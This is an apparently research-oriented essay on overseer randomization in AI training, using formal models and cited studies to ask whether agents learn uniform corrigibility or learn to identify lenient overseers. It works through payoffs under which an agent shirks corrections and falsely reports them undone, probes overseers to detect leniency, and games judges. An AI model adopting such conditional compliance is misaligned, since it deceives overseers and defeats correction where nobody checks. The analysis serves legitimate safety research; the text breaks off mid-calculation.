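# Does Randomizing Overseers in Training Teach an AI to Ignore Who Is Overseeing It, or to Work It Out?

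## What randomizing the overseer is meant to achieve, and how it could go wrong

Overseer randomization is a proposed way to train AI agents in which the person or program judging an agent's work changes at random between training episodes. It aims to produce an agent that accepts correction from whoever is in charge, because the agent never had a single judge whose habits it could learn. But an agent facing many judges might learn to tell them apart and obey some better than others.

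### Learning from a judge

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action, so that actions that preceded a high reward become more likely. Each attempt at the task is called an episode. For an agent built on a language model, an action is a stretch of text or a command to a computer.

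The rules of chess determine the reward, but most office work has no such rules, so someone or something has to judge it. The overseer is whoever or whatever judges, rewards or corrects the agent, which may be a person, a second AI model or an automated test. An overseer that assigns the score is also a grader, and the person the agent works for is its principal. The same person can be overseer, grader and principal.

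Suppose a coding agent at a software company receives a bug report, edits the code and submits the change with a short summary. One of three reviewers then scores the change. The strict reviewer reads every line and reruns the tests. The lenient reviewer reads the summary and approves nearly everything. The unskilled reviewer is careful but cannot follow the code, so judges it by whether the program starts and the explanation sounds right. While fixing the bug, the agent has also changed a deployment script that nobody asked it to touch, and whichever reviewer is on duty tells it to undo that edit. The strict reviewer will check that it did, the lenient one will not check, and the unskilled one could not tell.

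The overseer type consists of the features of an overseer that change which behavior is rewarded, including strictness, skill, tastes, and how often the overseer checks. A reviewer's name is not part of the type, though it may reveal the type.

The order to undo the edit is a small case of corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through designated channels. It explains that such goals do not arise automatically, because many goals that an agent has only partly learned give it a reason to avoid further changes to them. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, want the agent's one overriding objective to be the principal's power to guide and correct it, so that it accepts shutdown or modification without resistance or deception. One training method they propose is reinforcement learning with simulated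 principals. Software can vary these principals freely, so such training would be a natural place to try randomization.

### How an agent fits itself to one judge

If the lenient reviewer scores every episode, the agent gains nothing by getting better at fixing bugs once its summaries are good enough to satisfy that reviewer. A similar problem appeared when Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small language models against judges fine-tuned to imitate a larger reference model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When the judges scored without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually got the maximum of 9 points from them, while the reference model's scores for the same models peaked and then fell. Using a bigger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

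A rising training score doesn't show that a model has improved. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) notes that when a model is trained on rubrics, which are scoring checklists, the training judge's score is bound to rise, whether the model improved or "merely learned the referee's quirks". The study therefore had two judges from different model families score the answers again without the rubric.

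Sometimes the flaw is in the scoring rule and has little to do with who applies it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an AI judge rewarded medical answers by adding up points from a checklist. Training raised a small model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to write answers four times as long, which collected easy points but made the urgent advice hard to find. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The same judge model produced both sets of scores, so a difference between judges cannot explain the gap. Adding a second judge with the same checklist would have left the same easy points available.

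### Drawing the overseer at random

Randomized training randomly picks some feature of the environment or the overseer for each episode. The software company could randomize the reviewer's identity (a name and account, or which AI model does the judging), the reviewer's style (tone, length of comments) and the reward rule (what earns points). If the company shuffles names without regard to how the reviewers score, a name doesn't help predict reward, and the agent gains nothing by attending to it. But the reward rule determines which behavior earns points, and a comment or two from the reviewer may reveal it.

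Randomizing the overseer is meant to separate rules that would otherwise earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. "Run right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward there, but if the coin moves around, only "get the coin" still earns it. Similarly, "write a fine summary" and "fix the bug" earn the same reward from the lenient reviewer, but using a strict reviewer in a third of the episodes makes their rewards differ.

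Randomizing the overseer is meant to produce overseer-invariant behavior, which stays the same when only the overseer's type changes. The most important such behavior is accepting correction. A different task or instruction may still call for different behavior. Invariant behavior can also be bad. An agent that defied all three reviewers would be invariant, and some tricks work on every judge. When Liu and colleagues switched to judges that reason before scoring, one of their trained models learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and append a note saying the refusal was correct. This fooled the reference model. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, and won about 90% of comparisons with a baseline model on a creative-writing benchmark. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference model's judging prompt several times to target the trick,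 but the model still failed to detect it. Drawing judges at random helps against such tricks only to the extent that the judges have different blind spots.

There is a more basic difficulty, and it shows in what randomized training asks for. Let *k* stand for the overseer type, *p(k)* for how often that type comes up, and *R_k* for the total reward it gives in an episode. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward:

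J(π) = Σ_k p(k) · E[R_k | π]

This sum doesn't penalize a policy for acting differently under different *k*. If telling the types apart doesn't reduce reward, a policy that gives each overseer the behavior that overseer rewards does at least as well as the best policy that treats them all alike.

The method has a precedent in robotics. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a puck. They randomized the masses, friction and other physical parameters for each episode, because policies tend to exploit the quirks of a single simulator. They also gave the policy a memory so it could infer the physics from recent events and adapt. Later work with a robot hand reported signs of the same kind of inference.

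### Four things the coding agent could learn

Overseer identification means inferring the current overseer's type from cues or feedback, whether or not the agent states the inference. An agent can identify its overseer and still be safe. The table lists what the coding agent might have learned from training under randomly drawn reviewers.

| Outcome | Does the agent register the reviewer's type? | Its ordinary work | Its response to the order to undo the edit |
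|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the reviewer | No | The same code and summary for everyone | Undoes the edit for all three |
| Tailored service | Yes | Terse notes for the strict reviewer, a plain-language walk-through for the unskilled one | Undoes the edit for all three |
| Conditional compliance | Yes | May or may not vary | Undoes it for the strict reviewer; leaves it in place for the others and reports it as undone |
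| Unused identification | Yes | The same code and summary for everyone | Undoes the edit for all three |

In tailored service, the agent adapts the content or style of its help to the overseer but accepts correction equally from every type. Most companies would probably want this, since an explanation fit for an expert is of little use to a novice. In conditional compliance, how far the agent obeys rules or accepts correction depends on which type of overseer it infers it has. This need not involve an outright lie, as it does in the table. The agent might undo half the edit, or argue longer with the lenient reviewer before giving way.

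Unused identification is harder to classify. The agent behaves exactly as it would if it ignored who the reviewer was, and as long as nothing changes it is just as safe. But it already has the information it would need to comply conditionally, and further training could teach it to use that information. The information might also fade. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses a related case, a model that calculates whether playing along still serves its long-term goal, and suggests that extra reasoning might atrophy if training never exercises it. A language model may have ordinary reasons to keep track of whom it is dealing with, though, such as following the conversation, so it would be rash to count on the information fading.

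### Equal reward, unequal safety

Tailored service and conditional compliance can earn the same reward. Suppose there are three reviewers who come up equally often, and each can award one point. The strict reviewer awards it only if the edit is gone, and the other two award it whenever the agent reports that the edit is gone. An agent that always leaves the edit in place and reports it as undone averages two-thirds of a point, so training discourages that. An agent that tailors its explanations and always undoes the edit averages one point. An agent that undoes the edit only for the strict reviewer, and falsely tells the other two it is undone, also averages one point. Training uses only the points, so it doesn't favor either of these two agents.

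Even a small reward for the unrequested edit would also break the tie. If the edit makes the program start faster, and that is worth a tenth of a point wherever the edit survives, the conditionally compliant agent scores about 1.07 to the other agent's 1. Audits can remove this advantage. In this example, it would be enough to recheck one in ten of the episodes reviewed by the lenient and unskilled reviewers, and withdraw all points for a false report.

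In an early experiment, reward favored behaving differently when a supervisor was absent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small grid worlds built to test for unsafe behavior. In one of them, an agent can reach its goal by a long path or by a shortcut across a marked tile. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The agent loses one point for every step, and loses 30 points for crossing the tile only if the supervisor is present. The designers wanted the agent to take the long path in both cases, but both of the learning algorithms they tried learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

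This is unsurprising, since the reward openly favored the shortcut and the agents could plainly see whether the supervisor was present. A reviewer's leniency is a subtler cue. Still, the result shows that random variation alone is not enough to make an agent indifferent to its overseer. The supervisor was equally likely to be present or absent, so the agents got practice in both situations and could learn the difference. Leike and colleagues suggested penalizing the estimated mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If applied to the three reviewers, such a penalty would also discourage the agent from tailoring its explanations to each of them, unless it covered only the agent's response to corrections.

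Two policies can also earn the same reward in language-model training. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) scored only monitored episodes, so a model earned the same reward whether it always complied or complied only when watched. A model with implanted traits came to comply mainly when watched, while a control model without those traits showed no such difference in two of three environments. When rewards are equal, something else must determine which policy the model learns. Redwood Research argues more generally that quite different motivations can produce nearly the best-rewarded behavior, and that which one emerges depends on other properties, such as how simple each one is. One such motivation is reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking policy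 and an aligned one can look identical while a grader is watching.

The difference matters a great deal to the people who rely on the coding agent. Under tailored service, the agent restores the deployment script whoever gives the order, while under conditional compliance it does so only when the reviewer would notice if it didn't. Correction then fails in the cases where nobody is in a position to notice. Both agents would pass a trial run with strict reviewers.

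Training scores therefore cannot show which of the four outcomes has occurred, and the other evidence is mostly indirect, since no published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent under randomly drawn overseers and then measured its acceptance of correction. Mathematical models can be used to work out when an agent benefits from telling conditions apart. Researchers have also trained robots and game-playing agents with varied physics or partners and recorded what the policies learned. Other experiments have varied the source of feedback to language models, and AI developers have published observations of models that reason about their graders during training. Researchers can test an agent in three ways. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a chosen property from a network's internal activations, can show whether the agent represents the reviewer's type at all.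 An intervention test changes what the agent takes the reviewer to be, holds the task fixed, and measures whether the agent still undoes the edit. Researchers can also use a held-out overseer, a type that never appeared in training, such as a reviewer who is strict about the code but careless about following up corrections.

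## Formal models: when random variation in training rewards identification

Average reward doesn't penalize an agent for treating overseer types differently, so the question is whether the agent gains by doing so. That depends on how much it can find out about its overseer before it has to act. Theorists have studied this problem mostly for robots and games. Their results show fairly precisely when the best policy ignores the type and when it exploits it, although training doesn't always find the best policy.

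### Why the best policy uses the posterior

The overseer's type *k* stays fixed for the whole episode, and nobody tells the agent what it is. Before the episode begins, its probability is *p(k)*, the prior. After that the agent has only a history *h*, which contains the overseer's messages so far, its own actions and any scores it has seen. Some histories are more likely under one type than under another. Bayes' rule converts this into a posterior, which is the probability of each type given the history:

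p(k | h) = p(k) · P(h | k) / P(h)

Consider a single decision after the history *h*. Let *r(a, k)* be the reward that action *a* earns under type *k*, and let *π(a | h)* be the probability that the policy takes that action. The average reward is

J(π) = Σ_k p(k) Σ_h P(h | k) Σ_a π(a | h) · r(a, k)

By Bayes' rule, p(k) · P(h | k) equals P(h) · p(k | h). Substituting this and reordering the sums gives

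J(π) = Σ_h P(h) Σ_a π(a | h) · [ Σ_k p(k | h) · r(a, k) ]

The bracket is the average reward for action *a*, with each type weighted by its posterior probability. A policy with memory can choose separately after each history, so it does best by always taking the action with the largest bracket. The posterior appears because the agent's reward depends on a hidden type, while its choice can depend only on the history. An agent that maximizes average reward therefore acts as if it had computed the posterior, even without an instruction to identify the overseer or any internal process resembling Bayes' rule.

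If the episode contains several decisions, each action also affects what the agent sees next. The bracket must then include future reward, and an action can be worth taking only because the overseer's reaction to it reveals the overseer's type.

### A worked example

Suppose half of overseers are lenient and half are strict, and one of them tells the coding agent to undo an edit. If the agent complies, it earns 1 point from either type. If it shirks, by leaving the edit in place and reporting it as undone, it earns 1.25 points from a lenient overseer and nothing from a strict one.

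If *q* is the posterior probability that the overseer is lenient, shirking earns 1.25*q* on average. This exceeds the payoff of 1 for complying only when *q* is above 0.8. Without any cue, *q* is 0.5, so shirking would earn 0.625 on average and the agent should comply.

Suppose the overseer's opening message looks either lenient or strict, and its appearance matches the overseer's true type 75% of the time. After a lenient-looking message, *q* is 0.75 and shirking would earn about 0.94. The best policy is still to comply with everyone, even though the agent has learned something about its overseer. If the message matches the type 90% of the time, *q* rises to 0.9 and shirking earns 1.125, so the best policy is to shirk after a lenient-looking message.

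Two weak cues can together change the agent's behavior even when neither would alone. A 75%-accurate cue that points to leniency triples the odds that the overseer is lenient. Two such cues, if they are independent given the overseer's type, raise the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, which is again a posterior of 0.9. Two comments in the same friendly tone may not be independent, so together they may provide little more evidence than one.

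| Evidence about the overseer | Posterior of leniency when all of it looks lenient | Average reward of the best policy | Gain over always complying | Compliance with strict overseers | Compliance with lenient overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One cue, 75% accurate | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Two independent cues, each 75% accurate | 0.9 | 1.039 | 0.039 | 94% | 44% |
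| One cue, 90% accurate | 0.9 | 1.0625 | 0.0625 | 90% | 10% |
| One perfect cue | 1 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 100% | 0% |

With the 90% cue, half of all messages look lenient, and shirking after each of those gains 0.125 points, or 0.0625 per episode on average. When both of the 75% cues look lenient, the posterior is the same, but this happens in only 31% of episodes, so the average gain is smaller. In either case the reward changes much less than the behavior. The 90% cue raises the average reward by about 6% while compliance with lenient overseers falls from 100% to 10%, so someone watching only the reward curve could easily miss the change in behavior.

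The threshold depends on the payoffs. If complying earns *c*, and shirking earns *b* from a lenient overseer and *s* from a strict one, shirking pays when

q > (c − s) / (b − s)

If the strict overseer took away 3 points for shirking, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to about 0.94. Harsher penalties would raise it further, but it stays below 1 as long as *b* is larger than *c*. The strict overseer's penalty doesn't deter an agent that knows its overseer is lenient, which is why the gridworld agents of Leike and colleagues took the shortcut when the supervisor was away. The designer can also make lenient overseers rarer. If they appear in fewer than about 31% of episodes, a single lenient-looking message that is 90% accurate leaves the posterior below the original threshold of 0.8, though a perfect cue still makes shirking the better choice.

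Longer episodes can give the agent a reason to test its overseer. Suppose the same overseer issues several corrections, the agent sees its score after each one, and there are no other cues. Shirking on the first correction loses 0.375 points on average, but the score shows whether the overseer is strict or lenient. Half the time the overseer is lenient, and the agent then gains an extra quarter point on every later correction by continuing to shirk. Testing matches constant compliance on average when there are four corrections and beats it when there are five, earning 5.125 points against 5. If a strict overseer instead ends the episode as soon as it catches the agent, with no further points, testing earns less on average than constant compliance, however long the episode.

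### Results for agents with memory

The same reasoning applies to whole episodes. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets it out for memory-based meta-learning, in which a network with memory learns to adapt to new tasks by training on many related ones. The simplest case in the paper is predicting the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Training draws a new coin for each episode, and the network's loss depends on the tosses but not directly on which coin produced them. The best the network can do is to average the forecasts for all the possible coins, weighted by each coin's posterior probability.

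The weights in this average change with every toss. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the best forecast for heads is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on episodes of ten tosses. Its memory states formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, with a place for each combination of heads and tails counts. The network's weights stay fixed during an episode, so it adapts only through its memory. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) points out that a language model's context window can serve as this memory.

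For tasks that involve actions, Ortega and colleagues show how to train toward the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the policy that does best on average over the hidden tasks. They also argue that something similar can happen when nobody has set up a range of tasks. An agent with limited memory that learns from one long stream of data must keep returning to some of the same memory states, and each return works like the start of a new episode with a different hidden starting point. They warn that it is hard to control what an agent learns to infer this way. An AI developer whose graders happen to differ may therefore be running a kind of overseer randomization without planning to.

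In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) work out how much reward an agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in. Domain randomization is the usual name in robotics for training under randomly varied simulations. They describe each simulated environment as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states and actions, how actions change the state, and the rewards. Training picks one of *M* such environments at random for each episode of *H* steps. They define the gap as the difference in total reward between a policy built for the actual environment and the policy that is best on average.

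If every two environments differ noticeably in at least one situation, the gap grows only as a power of the logarithm of *H*, so in a long episode the agent earns nearly as much as if it had known the environment from the start. If some environments are almost indistinguishable, the gap can grow as the square root of *H*, but the average loss per step still shrinks toward zero.

Chen and colleagues' proof for clearly different environments constructs a policy that goes to the situations where the environments differ, eliminates candidates, and then acts optimally in the one that remains. Suppose this policy loses at most *C* points in any environment. The policy with the highest average reward must then lose at most *C* on average, and so at most *M* times *C* in any one of the *M* equally likely environments. This limits how much reward the best policy can lose, but it doesn't show that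 the policy works by elimination. Chen and colleagues say they know nothing about it except that it is optimal.

The guarantees also require mistakes to be recoverable: the agent must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to *H*. Testing the overseer was no longer worthwhile, for a similar reason, when the strict overseer could end the episode.

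Chen and colleagues vary the physics, but they note that their results extend easily to environments with different rewards, which is what matters for overseers. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same setup, with a prior over environments and a best policy for the resulting mixture. For the coding agent, the theory implies that the easier the overseers are to tell apart and the longer the episode, the closer an optimal agent's reward comes to what it would get if told the overseer's type at the start. This is unwelcome because, in the worked example, that reward includes the extra quarter point for shirking under a lenient overseer.

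### When one behavior for every overseer is best

The best policy ignores the type if the same behavior is best under every type. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, derive this for an agent that has trained on only some of the situations it will meet. They model its uncertainty as if each episode placed it in a random environment consistent with its training, and call this model an epistemic POMDP (a POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything relevant). In general, the best policy adapts during the episode, because the agent's experience contains information about the hidden environment. But when a single policy is optimal in every environment, the agent doesn't need to know which one it is in. Training can meet this condition for overseers by making compliance earn the most reward under every type, for instance with audits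 that remove the lenient overseer's extra quarter point.

A policy can be optimal under nearly every type and still do badly on average. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with two environments and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying always earns nothing. Switching earns 1 point per step in the common environment and loses a large amount in the rare one. If the rare environment comes up 1% of the time and switching loses 200 points there, an agent that always switches loses about 1 point per step on average. It does worse than an agent that picks actions at random, even though switching is optimal in 99% of episodes.

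An agent might earn the most reward by complying under 99 types of overseer and by shirking under the hundredth. If it can recognize the hundredth type with certainty, its best policy is to shirk whenever that type appears.

Invariance can also be optimal because the agent can't learn enough in time, as with the single 75% cue. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) studies this with a choice between two slot machines. One always pays 0. The other's average payoff is redrawn each episode from a distribution centered on −1, so it is usually the worse machine, and its individual payoffs vary randomly around that average. The best strategy is to try the second machine some number of times and then settle on whichever looks better.

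Lange and Sprekeler found that the best number of trials is sometimes zero. This happens when the machine's average varies so little between episodes that the machine is very unlikely to be the better choice. It also happens when the average varies a lot but individual payoffs are so noisy that the agent would run out of time before it could benefit from what it learned. The boundary between adapting and not adapting is sharp, and adapting is best under a wider range of conditions when episodes are longer. An agent that behaves the same way with every overseer during short tasks might therefore have good reason to adapt during long ones.

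Lack of memory can also prevent adaptation. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two systems. At each step, a number is multiplied by 1.1 in one system and by −1.1 in the other, and the controller may add a correction to keep the number from growing out of control. No fixed multiple of the current value works as a correction for both systems, because any multiple that steadies one makes the other worse. But subtracting 0.21 times the previous value works for both.

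The reason is that the previous value carries information about the system. The current and previous values usually have the same sign under 1.1 and opposite signs under −1.1, so one fixed rule pushes in the right direction in either case. The controller stores nothing that looks like a guess about which system it is in, but its response still depends on the system. An agent could similarly adapt to its overseer without forming an explicit belief about the overseer's type.

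An agent without memory may do best by being cautious. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, each of two risky actions earns 1 point in one environment and loses 2 in the other, while a safe action always earns 0. If the environments are equally likely and the agent can't remember its rewards, it should always take the safe action, even though one of the risky actions would earn more in each environment. An agent with memory could try one risky action and learn from the result.

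Roboticists see similar caution in practice. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) reports that domain randomization tends to produce overly conservative policies when the physics or the rewards vary widely. The teaching text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that broad randomization can favor actions that work tolerably across many models over actions that work well in any one. This is a drawback for robots, and a common remedy is to have the policy estimate the hidden parameters from its recent history. For an agent's response to correction, however, designers want the cautious policy, and having the agent estimate the hidden parameters would undermine it.

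A language-model agent needs its conversation history to do its work, so removing its memory is hardly practical. A designer could remove names and evaluative comments from what the agent sees, but this only weakens the cues. The agent also doesn't need memory to use a cue that is visible when it decides.

Training to maximize the agent's reward under its worst overseer type, instead of its average reward, protects against shirking only when the agent could be wrong about who is overseeing it. With the 90% cue, an agent that shirks after lenient-looking messages earns 1.225 from lenient overseers but only 0.9 from strict ones, because it sometimes mistakes a strict overseer for a lenient one. Constant compliance earns 1 from both, so it has the better worst case. With a perfect cue, an agent that shirks only under lenient overseers earns 1.25 from them and 1 from strict ones, so its worst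 case is as good as that of constant compliance.

Designers can move training toward such an objective. Ortega and colleagues suggest changing how often each task appears according to how well the agent does on it, which here would mean drawing strict overseers more often once an agent starts to lose points with them. A Bayes-optimal agent considers only average reward, but *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that modified meta-training made agents sensitive to risk and to ambiguity, so that they acted differently when they lacked knowledge. Sensitivity to ambiguity could make an agent more careful with an overseer it can't identify, but it wouldn't change how the agent treats an overseer it recognizes as lenient.

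### What training finds

All of this describes the best policy, and Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches that policy. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using simple tasks whose best policy they could calculate exactly. In ten tasks, the networks predicted the next observation, and in four, they chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Each episode had 20 steps and new hidden parameters. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent, and repeated training runs converged on the same behavior.

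The networks' memory also held much the same information as the Bayes-optimal agent's, probably with some redundant detail, such as the order of outcomes where only the counts mattered. But in the slot-machine tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could map even untrained networks' memory states closely onto the Bayes-optimal agent's. They suspect that a large untrained network gives nearly every history its own memory state, which preserves the information by accident. So finding the overseer's type in a network's memory wouldn't prove that training put it there or that the policy uses it. The researchers also caution that training may not reach the best policy on more complex tasks.

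When adapting has only a small benefit, chance can decide whether a network learns to do it. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, under conditions where adapting was slightly better than not adapting. Some learned to explore the uncertain machine, and others never tried it. When adapting was clearly better or clearly worse, all of the networks learned similar strategies. If overseer training behaves the same way, two training runs with the same overseers could produce one agent that adapts to them and one that doesn't, and testing one would reveal little about the other.

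An agent can also fail to learn adaptive behavior because it never needs it during training. Ghosh and colleagues had an agent guess what item of clothing an image showed, with a penalty for each wrong guess, until it got the answer right. The agent learned the answers for its training images, so it had no need for second guesses. When it guessed wrong on a new image, it repeated that guess at every step. A version that ruled out its failed guesses did better on new images, although the two did equally well on the training set. An agent whose training overseers are obvious from the first message might likewise learn a fixed response to each, without learning to gather evidence about an overseer it cannot easily identify.

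The proofs that training by gradient ascent finds the best policy cover simple control problems. The method repeatedly adjusts a policy in whichever direction raises its average reward. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, prove that it reaches the optimum for a class of linear systems if training draws new systems at every step and uses suitable settings. Fujinami and colleagues prove a similar result for controllers with memory, but only if the systems are similar enough for one controller to do well on all of them. Training must also start from a controller that already stabilizes them all at no more than eight times the lowest possible cost. Their guarantee therefore holds where telling the systems apart matters least, and it doesn't cover overseers who reward opposite behaviors. Even a guarantee of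 reaching the optimum wouldn't be reassuring if the optimum is to shirk under lenient overseers.

The worked example suggests how an agent might keep complying even when shirking under lenient overseers would earn more. If the agent starts out complying almost always and its rare shirking is unrelated to the overseer's message, shirking earns 0.625 points on average, compared with 1 for complying, so training makes it rarer. If the agent instead shirks slightly more often after lenient-looking messages that are 90% accurate, that shirking earns 1.125 points and training makes it more common.

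The result may depend on whether the agent can already tell the messages apart when it first tries shirking. A robot controller with random starting weights has to learn these distinctions from scratch. A language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing, so it can probably tell a lenient reviewer from a strict one before reinforcement learning begins. But if it already complies so reliably that it never tries shirking during training, it won't discover the extra reward.

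## Formal models: adapting help to a person versus adapting obedience to an overseer

An agent that works out who is overseeing it can use that knowledge to explain its work better, or to decide whether it has to obey an order. Reward alone won't distinguish these uses, so a designer who wants only one of them needs to define the difference precisely enough to test it.

### What may vary and what may not

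The agent may adapt the content and style of its help to the person, but the probability that it accepts a legitimate correction must not depend on how lenient, skilled or attentive it thinks the overseer is.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, supply most of what this criterion needs. They study an agent that may receive a request to shut down, and they call it obedient if

P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1

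The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, whether or not it would have come up otherwise. This matters because an agent that hides its mistakes from a lenient reviewer may never receive an order from that reviewer, so its record would show no disobedience even if it would ignore such an order.

The same notation extends to overseer types. Let *A(k)* be the probability that the agent carries out a legitimate correction when a tester imposes both the correction and the overseer type *k*, and keeps the task fixed:

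A(k) = P(correction takes effect | do(correction), do(type = k), task)

The agent passes if *A(k)* is the same for every type and close to 1. For the coding agent, "takes effect" means the edit to the deployment script is gone, regardless of what the agent reports. The agent may object first, and may word its objection more simply for a novice, but it must yield to every reviewer who insists.

Carey and Everitt add two conditions to obedience. The agent must leave the human able and willing to request shutdown whenever shutdown would be better, and shutting it down must do no harm, since otherwise it could escape correction by making itself indispensable. An agent that talks unskilled reviewers out of giving orders violates the first condition even if it obeys every order they do give. Carey and Everitt also stress that these properties depend on the particular human as well as the agent,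 so showing that an agent meets the conditions with strict reviewers doesn't show that it would meet them with others.

### When authority differs

An AI system may properly obey an order from one overseer and refuse the same order from another. Its developer may be entitled to change its rules, while a user may stop their own task but not switch off the safeguards. The criterion allows for this by applying only to "legitimate" corrections, which are those given by someone with the authority to give them. It therefore compares overseers with the same authority.

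*Corrigibility Transformation* makes a similar distinction by designating channels for updates, which the designer can define as broadly or narrowly as needed. In one of its experiments, the desired behavior is to disable an improper shutdown signal and accept a proper one.

An agent may also have to infer who has authority. A hurried, misspelled order looks less likely to come from an administrator, and if the agent ignores it for that reason, the overseer's apparent carelessness has affected compliance. It would be safer to tie authority to something the agent doesn't have to judge, such as a login that separate software checks. A tester can then hold the login fixed and vary everything else.

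| What the agent infers about the person | May its help vary? | May its acceptance of correction vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes and expertise | Yes | No |
| Leniency and attention | Yes, for instance by adding checks of its own when nobody else will look | No |
| Authority | Yes | Yes, but only as far as the authority differs |

Some people should have no authority over a machine. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game*, it would be irresponsible for an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. The criterion lets the car's designer decide in advance that small children can't give it orders, but it doesn't let the car judge each passenger's competence during the trip, because the same judgment would let it overrule a drowsy adult. As a result, the car will sometimes obey a drowsy adult who is wrong.

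### Inference that people want

In an assistance game, a human and a robot act together and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game and proves that the robot can act optimally using only the current state of the world and its belief about the human's reward. A central part of the robot's job is therefore to infer what kind of person it is helping.

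In one of their examples, a human wants office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items herself, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If her θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her and one of each is worth 1. The robot initially treats every θ as equally likely and assumes she considers only the value of her own two items. If she makes two paperclips, it will estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, it will conclude that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. So she does better by giving up 0.04 on her own items to inform the robot.

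The approach has also worked in a larger setting. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a method that produced effective assistance in Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals.

Personalized preference learning applies similar inference to language models. The usual method fits one reward model to everybody's choices between pairs of answers. If 60% of users prefer terse notes and 40% prefer a walk-through, that model scores terse notes higher for everyone, which suits only the 60%. Poddar and colleagues (2024) instead infer a compact description of each user from a few of their earlier choices, and the reward model uses that description to score new answers.

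Such a description could also include traits that should not affect obedience. For example, a user's choices may reveal that they like confident reports and never look at the code. A designer who personalizes the reward for answers should therefore keep the reward for accepting corrections separate.

A robot that infers a person's goal purely to help can still leave that person unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the human's shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the human is working as if alone treats a side block as weak evidence, because it is consistent with both shapes. If the robot initially assigns probability *b* to the human's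 shape, a side block can raise that probability to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is 0.25, this limit is 0.4, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. A block on top doesn't help either, since it fits only the wrong shape.

The robot can solve this problem by assuming that the human knows the robot is watching and chooses blocks to send it a message. It can then identify the human's shape from the side block after a single move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for a class of games in which each goal can be matched to a distinguishing action. Critics have objected that such a robot relies more on its assumptions about the human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if those assumptions are wrong, the robot responds more to what the human does, which gives the human more control.

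### The off-switch calculation

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether the human would want it. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or block it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because the human will block it only if it is bad.

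The result changes when the overseer makes mistakes. Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the overseer judges correctly with probability *a*, a good action goes ahead with probability *a* and a bad one with probability 1 − *a*. Deferring is then worth

6a − 4(1 − a) = 10a − 4

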